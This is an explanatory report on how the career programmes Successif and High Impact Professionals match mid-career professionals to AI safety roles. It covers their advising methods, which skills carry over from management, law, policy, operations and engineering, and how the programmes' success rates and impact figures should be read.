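# Moving from an established career into AI safety work: how advisers match existing skills to roles, and how often it succeeds

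## How do Successif and High Impact Professionals match people to roles?

AI safety is the effort to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including catastrophes that could end human civilisation. Two small nonprofits, Successif and High Impact Professionals (HIP), help people move into it, or into other work they consider valuable, from established careers in management, law, policy, operations or engineering. Both grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. Their main programmes are free. Successif now concentrates on AI risk, while HIP serves many causes, including AI safety.

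Paid jobs in AI safety fall roughly into three groups. Technical staff study how AI systems behave, test them for dangerous abilities and develop ways to keep them under control. Governance and policy staff work in government, think tanks or advocacy groups, where they research, draft or argue for laws, standards and company practices. Operations and support staff manage projects and people, recruit, handle money and contracts, and deal with the press. The groups overlap. For example, someone who manages researchers at a technical organisation may never write code.

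When Successif opened its AI programme in October 2023, it argued that dangerous AI might arrive soon, so the field needed experienced people who could do a job without years of further study. It said they would also be better at managing others, bring professional networks and be able to mentor younger colleagues. These arguments rest on general plausibility, as Successif offered no comparison of how mid-career and junior recruits had performed.

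### From EA Pathfinder to an AI programme

Ben Snodin had made the same argument a year and a half earlier. In spring 2022, his *Mid-career people* urged professionals sympathetic to EA to switch to working for its organisations. Snodin had spent five years in finance before joining an Oxford research institute, and he thought people like him could "hit the ground running" when those organisations had few managers to spare for training. By the end of June, he and Claire Boine had a website advertising career advice for this group.

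Successif says it was created in May 2022 under the name EA Pathfinder. A year later, in the post that introduced it to the EA community, it said it was founded because many experienced people shared EA's values but did not work on its causes, as they lacked information or misunderstood what was open to them. The existing advice did not help much, since 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit from the same movement, wrote mostly for young people.

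Successif's advising at first covered global health, animal welfare, climate change, biological risks and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Of the 102 former advisees on whom Successif based its early lessons, 44 had expressed an interest in global health and development when they applied and 38 in AI safety (they could name more than one cause). Starting with its October 2023 programme, Successif kept one-to-one advising mainly for people who wanted to work on AI risk. Others could still join peer support and group coaching, or be referred elsewhere.

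Successif has since added and dropped services. In October 2024, the EA Forum's *Successif* entry listed a concierge service for senior professionals, workshops, mentoring, women's leadership sessions and matching with opportunities. In *AMA*, a question session with career advisers on the EA Forum in July 2025, the organisers introduced Successif simply as a provider of tailored one-to-one guidance on moving into technical AI risk or AI governance. More recently, the *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, a free 17-week course, offers mentoring, a final project and a publishable op-ed to professionals in AI safety and policy. That description comes from an AI-generated listing on an opportunities board, so it is evidence only of what Successif advertises.

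Successif's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's records show two grants in February 2023, totalling $778,570, for Successif's career advice. In 2024 it recommended a further $1,149,000 over two years, specifically for moving experienced professionals into work on catastrophic risks from AI. That makes about $1.93 million for advising. A later award of $227,000, listed in Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025), funded a separate consulting programme, RAISEimpact, which helps existing AI safety organisations improve their management.

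HIP has operated on much less money. Longterm Wiki, which copies funders' records, lists a general grant of $200,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2023. HIP also names EA Funds and the seed funding of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities, among its past sources of support. It says it had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in 2024 and 2025. A staff that small cannot advise hundreds of people individually, which largely explains how its programme is designed.

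### How a Successif adviser gets from a work history to a role

Successif describes its method across several posts and adapts the sessions to each person. The steps below are in the order most people would encounter them.

Successif screens applicants before advising them. In 2023 it wanted people with at least five years of professional experience who were "competent and promising", had some sympathy with its values and had begun to understand existential risk. A later Successif job advert, *Application Scorer*, describes a contractor who works two or three hours a week at $30 an hour, scoring applications against a weighted rubric, flagging dealbreakers and recommending an advising track for each candidate. Successif wants the scorer to judge potential as well as credentials, and to score consistently with colleagues. The advert doesn't give the weights, so applicants can't tell how much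 importance Successif gives to, say, fifteen years of management compared with a degree in computer science.

Those who get in work out with an adviser what they can do and what they want. The 2023 programme included skills assessment sessions, though Successif did not describe any test or scale for them. It did describe the *ikigai* exercise. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for a reason for living, and career coaches use it for a diagram of four overlapping questions:

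- What do you love?
- What are you good at?
- What can you be paid for?
- What does the world need?

The adviser looks for work that fits the person's answers to all four questions. When Successif covered six cause areas, the fourth question led to a discussion of which problem to work on. People who join the AI programme have mostly decided that already, so the adviser now has to use the other three questions to narrow the options.

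A public exchange from the 2025 question session gives some idea of how advisers match people to roles. A software engineer with ten years' experience wrote that travel and after-work socialising exhausted him, and asked whether any meaningful job would suit him. Moneer, a Successif adviser, suggested technical safety research, data science, backend infrastructure and the technical side of AI governance as areas where introverted engineers might thrive. He told the engineer to treat an organisation's culture as a selection criterion during hiring, asked which parts of his current work energised him, and proposed small trials such as open-source contributions. Moneer considered the engineer's temperament and existing skills before suggesting types of job, though this was a forum reply and not an advising session.

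Behind this sits the aptitudes framework, which Successif took from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An aptitude is a kind of work that a person is or could become very good at, and could use for many causes. Karnofsky (2021), in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, set the idea against the habit of choosing a cause and then aiming for a particular job in it. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.) His list includes:

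- building and running organisations, which takes in project management, recruiting, finance and corporate law
- rising to influence inside a government or similar institution
- research on the big questions about which risks matter and what to do about them
- communicating ideas to a particular audience
- founding organisations

This approach is practical because people can test an aptitude in their current job, whereas finding a suitable AI safety job open this year is partly luck. At almost any employer, a manager's skill shows up in promotions, performance reviews and the enthusiasm of close colleagues. For research, Karnofsky suggested a rougher test, in which someone with an excellent fit should mostly reach a set of milestones after about a year of full-time independent work, or two to three years at a day a week. The milestones include making several new and valid points, and having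 people whose judgment one respects agree with them. He also said that developing an aptitude doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

Successif therefore suggests that an experienced project manager might be most useful keeping an AI evaluation organisation on schedule. Someone who hopes to audit AI systems might do better to take an ordinary auditing job first and apply for the AI one later, as a stronger candidate. Successif recommends this kind of detour only where no more direct path would do more good. Even then, the delay is hard to reconcile with the original case for recruiting experienced people, which was that time is short. Two years in conventional auditing is worthwhile only if the AI auditing job still exists and still matters afterwards.

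The adviser can then compare the person with actual roles. Successif keeps an internal database of the types of job it thinks would do most to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. To build it, staff read organisations' strategy documents, interview experts and follow legal, political and technical developments. Each entry covers:

- the tasks of the job
- the skills and background it requires
- the organisations where the role could matter most
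- questions that interviewers often ask
- a way to assess a candidate's fitness for it

Successif published only part of this in 2023 because it did not want to help people with no interest in reducing risk win the same jobs. The worry is understandable, since a list of likely interview questions helps any candidate who reads it. But it means outsiders cannot check all the judgments behind Successif's matching, including which jobs it ranks as most valuable and why.

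Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* says that advisers help people identify what they lack for their target roles, set action items and check progress regularly, taking family commitments and money into account. To help fill some of these gaps, Successif announced free self-guided modules in 2023 on media advocacy, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research, with an optional exam and certificate. The modules taught skills such as negotiating a proposal or choosing a research method, while other organisations' courses covered the substance of AI policy.

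Advisers also help with obstacles other than missing skills. Successif reported in 2023 that it spent much of its advising time on what it calls giving permission: telling people that they may leave a corporate job, turn down an offer others are pressing them to accept, or write to someone they admire. Successif considers this its easiest intervention and says a surprisingly high proportion of people needed nothing else to take action.

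The last stage is the job search. Advisers comment on application materials, hold mock interviews, help people prepare for conferences and sometimes make introductions. Successif also offers to headhunt for employers' hard-to-fill roles and to find people for projects that have stalled because they lack a niche skill. It does not apply or network on anyone's behalf, or guarantee a job.

By July 2025, Successif had held over 400 advising sessions with more than 200 people, or around two each. That is fewer than its description of an ongoing relationship over weeks or months might suggest, but the average includes people who had just started and people who dropped out.

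### The Impact Accelerator Program

The main service of High Impact Professionals (HIP) is the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), a free six-week group course held online. 569 people took part in its first nine rounds. For the round from 26 October to 6 December 2026, HIP asks participants for two to three hours of individual work a week plus a 90-minute group session. The total is 21 to 27 hours, which a person can fit around a full-time job.

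HIP looks for mid-career or senior professionals who are sympathetic to EA, do not already work at what it calls a high-impact organisation, and have thought about how to do the most good. It calls these criteria guidelines and encourages doubtful cases to apply, but it still vets applicants. HIP's director, Nina Friedrich (2025), gives a reason in *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*. She suspects that when a programme admits weaker participants, the strongest ones leave. Her theory fits the programme's design, because participants in a peer group benefit mostly from one another.

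For the first round of the course, in May 2023, High Impact Professionals tentatively planned two weeks on the ideas of EA, two on the paths open to professionals and two on each person's barriers. The current outline focuses more on action. Participants explore their options and uncertainties, use what they learn to make a plan with specific steps, and start carrying it out before the course ends. A workbook provides each week's readings and tasks.

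The first tasks are small, such as adding a mission statement to a LinkedIn profile or writing to someone at an organisation of interest, and later ones are larger. HIP deliberately makes each week build on the one before, so that missing a week sets participants back.

Participants talk in pairs in the first group session. From the second week, they hold what HIP calls mastermind sessions, in which one member takes the "hot seat", describes the biggest obstacle or uncertainty in their plan, and listens while the others suggest ways around it. Volunteers facilitate almost all of the groups. Between sessions, a weekly message prompts everyone to book a call with another participant, whom they can choose using shared slides with short biographies.

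After the six-week course, groups meet for further sessions (two, according to HIP's description from the fifth round), and alumni can then join regular meetings. HIP also asks participants about their progress one, two and six months after the course, and every six months after that. These follow-ups support participants and provide HIP's figures on career changes.

One variant, an entrepreneurship track, adds a group of fellow would-be founders, a facilitator who has started organisations, and contacts at incubators. The other, the Career Impact Track, is a self-guided version with a workbook, weekly reminders and an accountability partner. HIP had piloted it by September 2025 but had not yet confirmed any career change from it.

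### The Talent Directory

HIP uses a separate database to put participants in front of employers, which neither the workbook nor the group does. The database lists people, whereas Successif's lists jobs. It began collecting names in December 2022 with High Impact Professionals' *Sign up for our Talent Directory* (2022), which invited anyone who identified with EA and wanted to work at a high-impact organisation to join. HIP might search the entries for organisations that were recruiting and, with a person's consent, might also publish their profile for any employer to find.

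The directory opened to recruiters with about 600 candidates and held more than 4,000 profiles by September 2025. At the launch, High Impact Professionals (HIP) explained that a profile could include a CV, the causes a person cared about, their availability, how long they had engaged with EA and, particularly relevant for managers, how many staff they had led and how much money they had managed. Recruiters can filter by type and level of experience, cause, location and familiarity with EA. HIP marks the profiles of people who have completed the IAP. It also labels more than 200 people "Top Candidates" because some 40 organisations had recommended them, for example after they reached the final stage of a hiring round and narrowly missed out on the job. Recruiters can probably learn more from this label than from anything candidates write about themselves, since another employer has already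 tested them. By September 2025, HIP had confirmed 22 hires through the directory, and it assumes that others go unreported.

### An adviser or a cohort

The two models differ mainly in who does the matching. At Successif, an adviser who follows the AI safety job market can tell a particular lawyer which roles to consider, so the quality of the match depends on that adviser's judgment and on a database that the public can see only in part. In the IAP, participants match themselves with help from peers, who may be headed for global health or animal welfare and know little about AI. These peers can spot a timid plan or an excuse, but they are less likely to know what an AI governance institute wants from a policy analyst.

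The IAP is broader than Successif, which narrowed its focus in 2023. Participants may decide that AI safety is the wrong cause for them, or that they would do more good by founding a charity, joining a board or donating part of their salary, and HIP counts all of these as worthwhile results. A fixed course with volunteer facilitators also costs less to expand than individual advice.

The choice depends mostly on what a person has already decided. Successif has more to offer someone who is convinced about AI risk but unsure which job to aim for. The IAP is the better start for someone who wants more useful work but has not settled on a cause, and its fixed end date suits people who tend to put such decisions off. The services can also work together. When Successif introduced itself in 2023, HIP replied that the programmes overlapped in their peer support and their work on personal barriers,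 and invited Successif to use the Talent Directory in its matchmaking.

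## Which skills carry over to which AI safety roles?

An adviser who suggests that a project manager consider running AI safety research projects assumes that the new job consists largely of things the manager already does. Labour economists have measured this kind of overlap between ordinary occupations. Their data do not cover AI safety, but the measure can help in thinking about how much a person's work would change in a given move.

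### The distance between two jobs

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How General Is Human Capital?*, studied how much of what people learn in one occupation stays useful in another. They used German surveys of 30,000 employees at a time, who reported which of nineteen tasks they did at work, such as repairing, selling, teaching, planning and managing personnel. For each occupation, the economists worked out what share of workers did each task. They then compared the lists of nineteen numbers for each pair of occupations:

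$$\text{distance}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{19} a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{19} a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{19} b_j^2}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of workers in occupation A who do task $j$, and $b_j$ is the share in occupation B. The distance is 0 when both occupations use the same mix of tasks and 1 when they have no tasks in common.

A draft of Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) gave the example of a carpenter, who can take more skills into cabinet making than into baking. The shortest move in their data was between paper processing and printing, at 0.002, and the longest was between banking and unskilled construction work. The economists calculated that workers who lost their jobs and found similar work took a 12% pay cut, while those who had to move to a very distant occupation lost almost three times as much. People also made shorter moves as they gained experience. Among university graduates,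 ten years at work shortened the typical move by 0.16, a large change relative to the average distance of 0.24. The figures cover only men in West Germany between 1975 and 2001, but they suggest that a mid-career professional has more to lose from a long move than a recent graduate.

One weakness of the measure is that it treats a move from engineering to management as being as long as the reverse. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020), reviewing later research, describes moves between occupations as asymmetrical. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues examined 70 million job changes and found that specialised skills often build on broader ones. An engineer who has led projects may be able to move into management, while a manager would need long training to become an engineer. The measure also leaves out knowledge of a field's organisations, arguments, people and customs,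 which many AI safety employers want as well.

### Five kinds of experience

People unsure what they have to offer could start by asking themselves what others most often come to them for advice about, and what their managers have said they are unusually good at. Both questions come from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*. Recent job postings and career guides point to the following career moves.

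| Previous work | AI safety roles to consider | Tasks that carry over | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Research manager, programme manager, chief of staff, chief operating officer | Planning projects, coaching and managing people, hiring | Context; for research managers, enough grasp of the research to comment on it |
| Law | Legal researcher, policy adviser | Analysing and drafting legal texts, testing arguments | Policy research; knowledge of AI |
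| Policy and government | Policy analyst or adviser, manager of governance researchers | Writing briefings, working with officials, reading legislation | Technical understanding of AI |
| Operations | Recruiting lead, head of operations, finance manager | Hiring, budgeting, contracts, building office systems | Little for finance; context for programme and talent work |
| Engineering and security | Software or research engineer, security specialist | Building, maintaining and protecting large systems | Machine learning; judgment about which research to do |

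Managers can probably switch most easily, by moving into research management. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors, was hiring research managers in October 2026. Its *Research Manager* posting describes a job of talking to researchers and mentors, making sure each project has a workable plan, running meetings and commenting on drafts. MATS asked for two to five years' experience in any mix of project management, people management, mentoring, research or policy work, and specifically welcomed product and project managers from technology companies. The salary in Berkeley was $130,000 to $180,000. On AI safety, MATS asked for commitment to its mission and familiarity with the basic ideas, which most people could learn in a short course.

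More senior posts require a better understanding of AI safety. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, suggests that a top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to thirty or more. But a chief operating officer or chief of staff also makes decisions on the leaders' behalf, such as how to budget if AI advances very quickly. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate with that kind of judgment. The guide recommends reading about AI safety, writing about it publicly and consulting part-time, and it tells experienced people to apply for jobs while they learn.

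Career changers may not need to study for long. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported that several respondents thought a fellowship, or a course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough context, except for technical research. Successif warns that some advisees spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying.

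Lawyers can do legal research for governments and think tanks. *Research Scholar 2026*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), advertised a one-year post in which scholars write papers, comment on proposed laws and prepare analyses for governments on request. LawAI looked for a legal background, which could come from a law firm, and deep knowledge of a relevant subject such as administrative law, liability or legislative drafting. The post offered $100,000 to $140,000, with more for senior scholars. LawAI adjusts its mentoring to what each recruit knows, so a good lawyer can learn much of the AI side on the job. LawAI also runs fellowships, and its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* reports that alumni have gone on to senior roles in the US government, the EU AI Office and leading AI companies.

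A courtroom lawyer's skills carry over less directly. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a barrister with over a decade in litigation and human rights argues that lawyers' practice in spotting ambiguity and testing evidence could improve how people evaluate AI models. This is more a research idea than a job, because the barrister is still working out how to apply those skills, for example by asking whether cross-examination would work on a model.

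Legal vacancies are also rare. Zurek (2026) analysed AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board over the three years to March 2026 in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. Only 44 had a legal tag, and 27 of those also had a policy tag. The tags record only the main skills for each job, and many jobs are never listed on the board, but a lawyer who can also do policy research can apply for more jobs.

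People from policy and government have many more openings, because about a quarter of the postings had a policy tag. They also have knowledge that is hard to teach. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, though few worked in governance. Those who discussed governance said the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how regulation was made, and Teichman concluded that they would learn this better inside a government office than from reading.

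The skills policy professionals lack are usually technical. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and field-builders had published about hiring, mentions unpublished evidence of a need for people who understand both technology and policy. Barnes's respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Some government jobs also require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree.

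Some policy people may prefer to manage governance researchers. The research institute GovAI sought a *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* with professional judgment who could communicate clearly with fellows and their supervisors. It considered research experience a strong plus but did not require it.

Not everyone in the field values government experience. Juliana, who has worked in public health for more than twenty years, said several people had told her that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety. Her account appears in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who hire or place them.

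Zurek distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance, where employers can usually hire outsiders, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or talent, where they usually want people with context on AI safety. The jobs most open to outsiders are scarce. Only 43 of the 3,654 postings had a finance tag, and most of those also had an operations tag.

MATS and 80,000 Hours disagree about how much specialist knowledge a recruiting lead needs. MATS, which is trying to fill more than 40 posts in a year, wants someone to write job descriptions, screen candidates, and design interviews and work tests. Its *Recruiting Lead* posting says an AI safety background is "definitely not required". 80,000 Hours thinks a recruiting lead needs to know the organisation's work especially well to recognise who would fit. Outsiders can build that knowledge through short contracts. 80,000 Hours mentions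 one person whose first role, helping to run an event, led to a referral for a full-time job.

The roles that suit an engineer depend largely on whether they want to build systems or do research. About a fifth of the postings involved software engineering, and nearly as many involved information security. At the six AI companies Zurek examined, almost half involved security. An experienced security specialist could do much the same work there as before. Teichman found that leading AI companies separate the people who test new safety ideas from those who build them into products. Product work requires senior software engineering skills, usually acquired over years in industry. But the companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff, so an engineer from outside may have to join in an ordinary engineering role first.

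Research requires the ability to choose promising questions and keep a project to a sensible size, which many good engineers have never needed to do. Teichman's interviewees considered this "research taste" perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Successif suggests replicating a published paper or contributing to evaluations of AI models, either of which also produces work to show employers. Engineering experience does help with AI coding tools. The interviewees said senior engineers noticed badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it.

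### The same job elsewhere, or a different job

Some of Successif's advisees keep the same job and change only their employer. They were already machine learning engineers, product managers, operations associates or research managers, and now do that work for an organisation that tries to reduce AI risk. Others are offered a different kind of role, and Successif gives four examples:

- A school principal with project management experience was offered a research manager post at an AI governance think tank.
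- An engineer was offered a communications role at a technical AI safety organisation.
- A digital designer became a project director at an AI alignment organisation, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- A consultant became a research manager at a technical AI safety organisation.

These career changes may be smaller than they sound, since consultants and research managers both plan projects and keep other people on schedule. Successif doesn't describe the four people's daily work, so it's hard to be sure. It also doesn't report how many advisees changed roles and how many kept the same one.

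80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* describes how Renn moved into the field without changing occupation. She spent over ten years in communications, for employers including the Red Cross and the United Nations, and now explains AI safety research to policymakers and the press at SaferAI. She found the job in five or six months, and did contract work for an AI research lab while she looked. She thinks her curiosity and ability to cope with constant change have been especially useful.

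After ten years in product management, mostly supplying data to investment banks, Cameron took a BlueDot course, hoping to do technical research. While doing the course project, Cameron found that their technical skills were rusty, so they looked for other kinds of role and became a research manager at MATS in January 2025. Getting that job took about 20 applications and 17 months from the decision to switch, partly because Cameron wanted a permanent job in London. Cameron has since moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Cameron's experience of managing people and projects carried over, but their technical experience was not particularly relevant.

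Nathan stayed in finance, but his tasks changed a lot. He had managed $20 billion of investment funds, which involved trading, programming and analysing data. He had also been studying for an MBA and a master's degree in computer science. He is now head of finance at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, where he values his general business skills and his patience with unglamorous work. He got the job through a general-interest form on Goodfire's website and says he was very lucky.

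These success stories show that such a career change is possible, but not how likely it is to succeed. 80,000 Hours interviewed people who had found jobs, and ended the article by inviting readers to apply for its advice. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had a similar background to Cameron's, with about fifteen years of senior experience with digital products, but found that organisations couldn't think of a way to use it.

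### From school principal to career adviser

Moneer, the Successif adviser who answered the introverted software engineer in July 2025, had only just changed fields himself. Moneer (2025), in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, describes how he did it. He ran a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in London in evaluation, which means judging whether programmes achieve their aims, and as a freelance consultant. During a year's self-funded break, he used skills from these jobs and from his studies in a series of small projects, many of them unpaid:

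- **Leading and coaching staff:** he mentored the director of an AI safety organisation every week and later joined its advisory board.
- **Evaluation:** he reviewed the plans of two EA groups, High Impact Medicine and EA Germany, for how their work would lead to results.
- **Quality control in education:** he interviewed participants and facilitators at BlueDot and suggested better ways for it to monitor its courses.
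- **Training teachers and leading youth groups:** he facilitated a group in High Impact Professionals' Impact Accelerator Program.
- **Sociology:** he designed a framework for coordinating efforts to expand the AI safety field, which became a prototype built with another professional.
- **Peace work in Israel and Palestine:** he wrote a course project on how methods for resolving conflict could help with AI governance.

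Moneer's projects gave him evidence to show employers, and he learned from them which work he enjoyed. The coaching and facilitating led him to consider jobs in developing other people's careers. He logged more than 170 actions over the year and estimates that about 40% of them were job applications and work tests. The rest were split about equally between projects, study and meeting people.

In June 2025, an AI governance think tank offered him a research manager post, but he and the think tank agreed that it would not give him the work-life balance he needed. The next month he became an adviser on AI law and policy at Successif. His own adviser there, whom he had met when they ran a conference session together, had referred him for the job.

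Moneer was hired by the organisation that was advising him, so his success is weaker evidence about the wider job market than it first seems. The think tank's offer is better evidence because it came from an independent employer. Successif also appears to use his story twice in its public advice, once as the school principal above and once as an advisee who volunteered for four organisations and was invited onto an advisory board. Moneer warns that he may be overrating his choices and underrating luck, and that his account leaves out people who tried the same things without success.

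### Which functions were scarce in 2026?

Experienced managers appear to be in demand. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which AI safety organisations said senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. Barnes's respondents had particular trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field. Technical organisations told Teichman that they lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Most of this evidence comes from organisations with an interest in attracting people, since 80,000 Hours wants applicants for its advice and MATS recruits research managers. But Zurek's count of job postings also suggests demand for managers, since 52% of 349 leadership posts had a management tag and only 9% had a research tag.

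Suitable people can be scarce even when many apply. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single special projects post.

Grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation should fund, are also scarce. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says there are too few, and acknowledges that 80,000 Hours depends on grants. In a May 2026 job advert, the funder Coefficient Giving wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that it had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

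It's less clear that experienced outsiders can fill the gap. Coefficient Giving told a reader that some specialist and senior roles required several years of experience, but that its generalist posts often suited people straight out of university. A grantmaker told Zurek that training a committed young person was usually better than hiring someone experienced from outside the community.

The evidence that the field needs more founders is more mixed. In another recruitment post, Coefficient Giving said it had received no promising applications for most of the AI safety work it wants to fund, including better reporting of AI incidents and technology for verifying international treaties. It was hiring recruiters to find people who could start these projects. Zurek found no solid evidence that the field had too few founders, and thought there might be enough potential founders but too little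 support for them. Experienced professionals who want to start a project can send Coefficient Giving a short expression of interest.

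## How many participants change jobs, and how much is due to the advice?

High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that 97 of the 569 people who had taken its Impact Accelerator Program by August 2026, or 17%, had moved into high-impact careers. That total covers every cause HIP supports, so the share who moved into AI safety is smaller. Successif doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure. It is also unclear how many of the 97 would have changed jobs anyway, because the method HIP describes for tracking participants does not compare them with similar people who never took the program.

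### Why has the share fallen?

HIP usually updates its total when it invites applications for a new round. The last three columns below follow from its totals.

| Date of report | Rounds | Participants | Moves | Share who moved | Participants added | Moves added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2 | 49 | 16 | 33% | – | – |
| November 2024 | 3 | 95 | 26 | 27% | 46 | 10 |
| March 2025 | 4 | 143 | 38 | 27% | 48 | 12 |
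| August 2025 | 6 | 284 | 55 | 19% | 141 | 17 |
| January 2026 | 7 | 359 | 76 | 21% | 75 | 21 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 359 | 79 | 22% | 0 | 3 |
| August 2026 | 9 | 569 | 97 | 17% | 210 | 18 |

The share has almost halved from the 33% given in High Impact Professionals' call for applicants, *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*. Much of the drop is probably due to timing, though the course may also have got worse as it grew. HIP published the latest total three days after the ninth round ended, and the eighth had finished only in May, so the 210 people in those two rounds had had less than four months to find a new job. Cameron, the product manager who became a research manager at MATS, needed 17 months. Of the other 359 participants, between 79 and 97 (22% to 27%) had moved by August 2026.

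People who took the course in 2024 had more time to move, and by September 2025 High Impact Professionals (HIP) counted 43 moves among 130 participants, or 33%. (HIP's summary for 2024 gives 122 participants, which would make it 35%.) HIP's total at the end of August 2025 was 55 moves, and High Impact Professionals (2024) had already attributed five to the 2023 pilot. That leaves about seven for the 141 people in the first two rounds of 2025. When counted at least nine months after the course, about a third of participants had moved, compared with about 5% of those who had finished more recently.

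For the same reason, dividing the increase in moves between two reports by the increase in participants is misleading. High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for Impact Accelerator Program* reported 76 moves among 359 people in January 2026, and in May the organization reported 79 among the same people. The three extra moves must have come from people who had finished the course months or years before.

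Timing may not explain everything. Rounds grew from fewer than 50 people in late 2024 to an average of 105 in 2026, and HIP may have admitted people who were less likely to change jobs. Jobs may also have become harder to get. HIP could largely settle this by publishing the share of each round that had changed jobs by one year after the course. It already asks participants for updates every six months, so it probably has most of the data.

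In August 2026 HIP also reported 215 people who had not moved but were "taking concrete actions" towards a high-impact career, such as skilled volunteering. Being in this group is weak evidence of a future move. Between January and May 2026 the group shrank from 167 to 160 people while the number of moves rose by only three, so at least four people left the group without a career change that HIP counted.

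### What counts as a high-impact career?

HIP's total includes people who founded charities, started companies to donate the profits, or joined organisations such as GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship, MATS and Malaria Consortium. Of those four, only MATS specialises in AI safety. Anyone who thinks AI is by far the most urgent problem would count fewer of these moves as successes than HIP does, as would anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

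In 2024, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda commented on *Impact Accelerator Program*, High Impact Professionals' (HIP's) fundraising page for the course on the crowdfunding site Manifund. He called 16 moves out of 49 "extremely impressive", but was unsure how far he would agree with HIP's idea of "high-impact" and asked what it meant. Friedrich, HIP's director, replied that she looked forward to discussing it in more detail soon. Seven months later, the comments on the page still contained no definition. The two may have discussed it privately, but that doesn't help anyone else interpret the figures.

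Neither the application posts from High Impact Professionals (HIP) nor its summary of 2025 results, which refers readers to a longer report on its website for full breakdowns, gives the number of moves into AI safety. *High Impact Professionals*, a profile by the charity-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, reports 88 career transitions as of 2025 but does not break them down by cause. By autumn 2026, HIP reported more than 140 transitions across all its programmes.

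A "transition" can include a return to the field. In one AI safety case that HIP has described, the participant had already worked in AI safety before taking a three-year break to concentrate on meditation. After the IAP, they became a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy, forecasting risks and planning for different scenarios. They later co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing that matters morally. They considered HIP's support pivotal in clarifying their goals and restarting their job search. The outcome was valuable, but a lawyer or manager with no background in the field can learn little from it about their own chances.

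### What has Successif published?

Successif has published less about outcomes. The lessons it shared in 2023 drew on 102 former advisees. It had also interviewed 24 past advisees in depth and ran a regular anonymous survey. This was a reasonable basis for describing what holds people back, such as fear of a pay cut or not knowing which jobs exist, but it doesn't show how many advisees found new work.

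One reader asked at the time for case studies or data on what the first year of advising had achieved. Another, who had worked at companies that offered management coaching, said the companies had struggled to show that employees who felt helped by the coaching managed people any better. Successif answered a question about how many advisees it had learned from, but gave no outcome data in the discussion.

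Two years later, after advising more than 200 people, Successif described practices that had "supported a majority of advisees in their transition success". This could mean that most advisees changed jobs, or that most of those who changed jobs had used the practices. Successif gives examples of people who received offers but doesn't give a total, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Successif may share more with its funders. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, ran an open call in 2026 for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It judged many of the career-advice applicants by how many transitions they could produce for their budget. It found that applicants monitored their results in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Common standards would make it much easier to compare an adviser with a group course. At present, a higher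 success rate could reflect a looser definition of success or a longer wait before counting transitions.

### How HIP values a career change

For 2025, HIP estimated that it supported more than 50 career transitions and produced $2.5 million in counterfactual impact (impact that would not have happened without it), or 16.2 times its costs. The year before, it reported 36 career changes and more than $1.8 million.

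HIP also removed a small number of transitions from its earlier counts because they "did not ultimately materialise". It had evidently counted some moves before they were certain, so its recent totals may shrink a little too.

To value a move, HIP estimates how much good the role does in a year, makes two adjustments and adds up the result over a limited period. The calculation amounts to:

$$\text{value} = \text{yearly impact of the role} \times a \times p \times \text{years counted}$$

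HIP calls $a$ the individual counterfactual and $p$ the programme counterfactual. Its short account of the method doesn't define them, but $a$ presumably reflects how much this person adds compared with whoever would otherwise have done the job, and $p$ reflects how much of the move was due to HIP. HIP counts only the first 2.5 years or the length of the contract, whichever is shorter.

Suppose a role does $100,000 of good a year, $a$ is 0.4 and $p$, HIP's share of the credit, is 0.5. Over 2.5 years, the move is worth $50,000. If $p$ were really 0.2, it would be worth $20,000. The 2.5-year limit is cautious, since many people stay in a field for longer, but the result still depends on $a$ and $p$, which nobody can observe.

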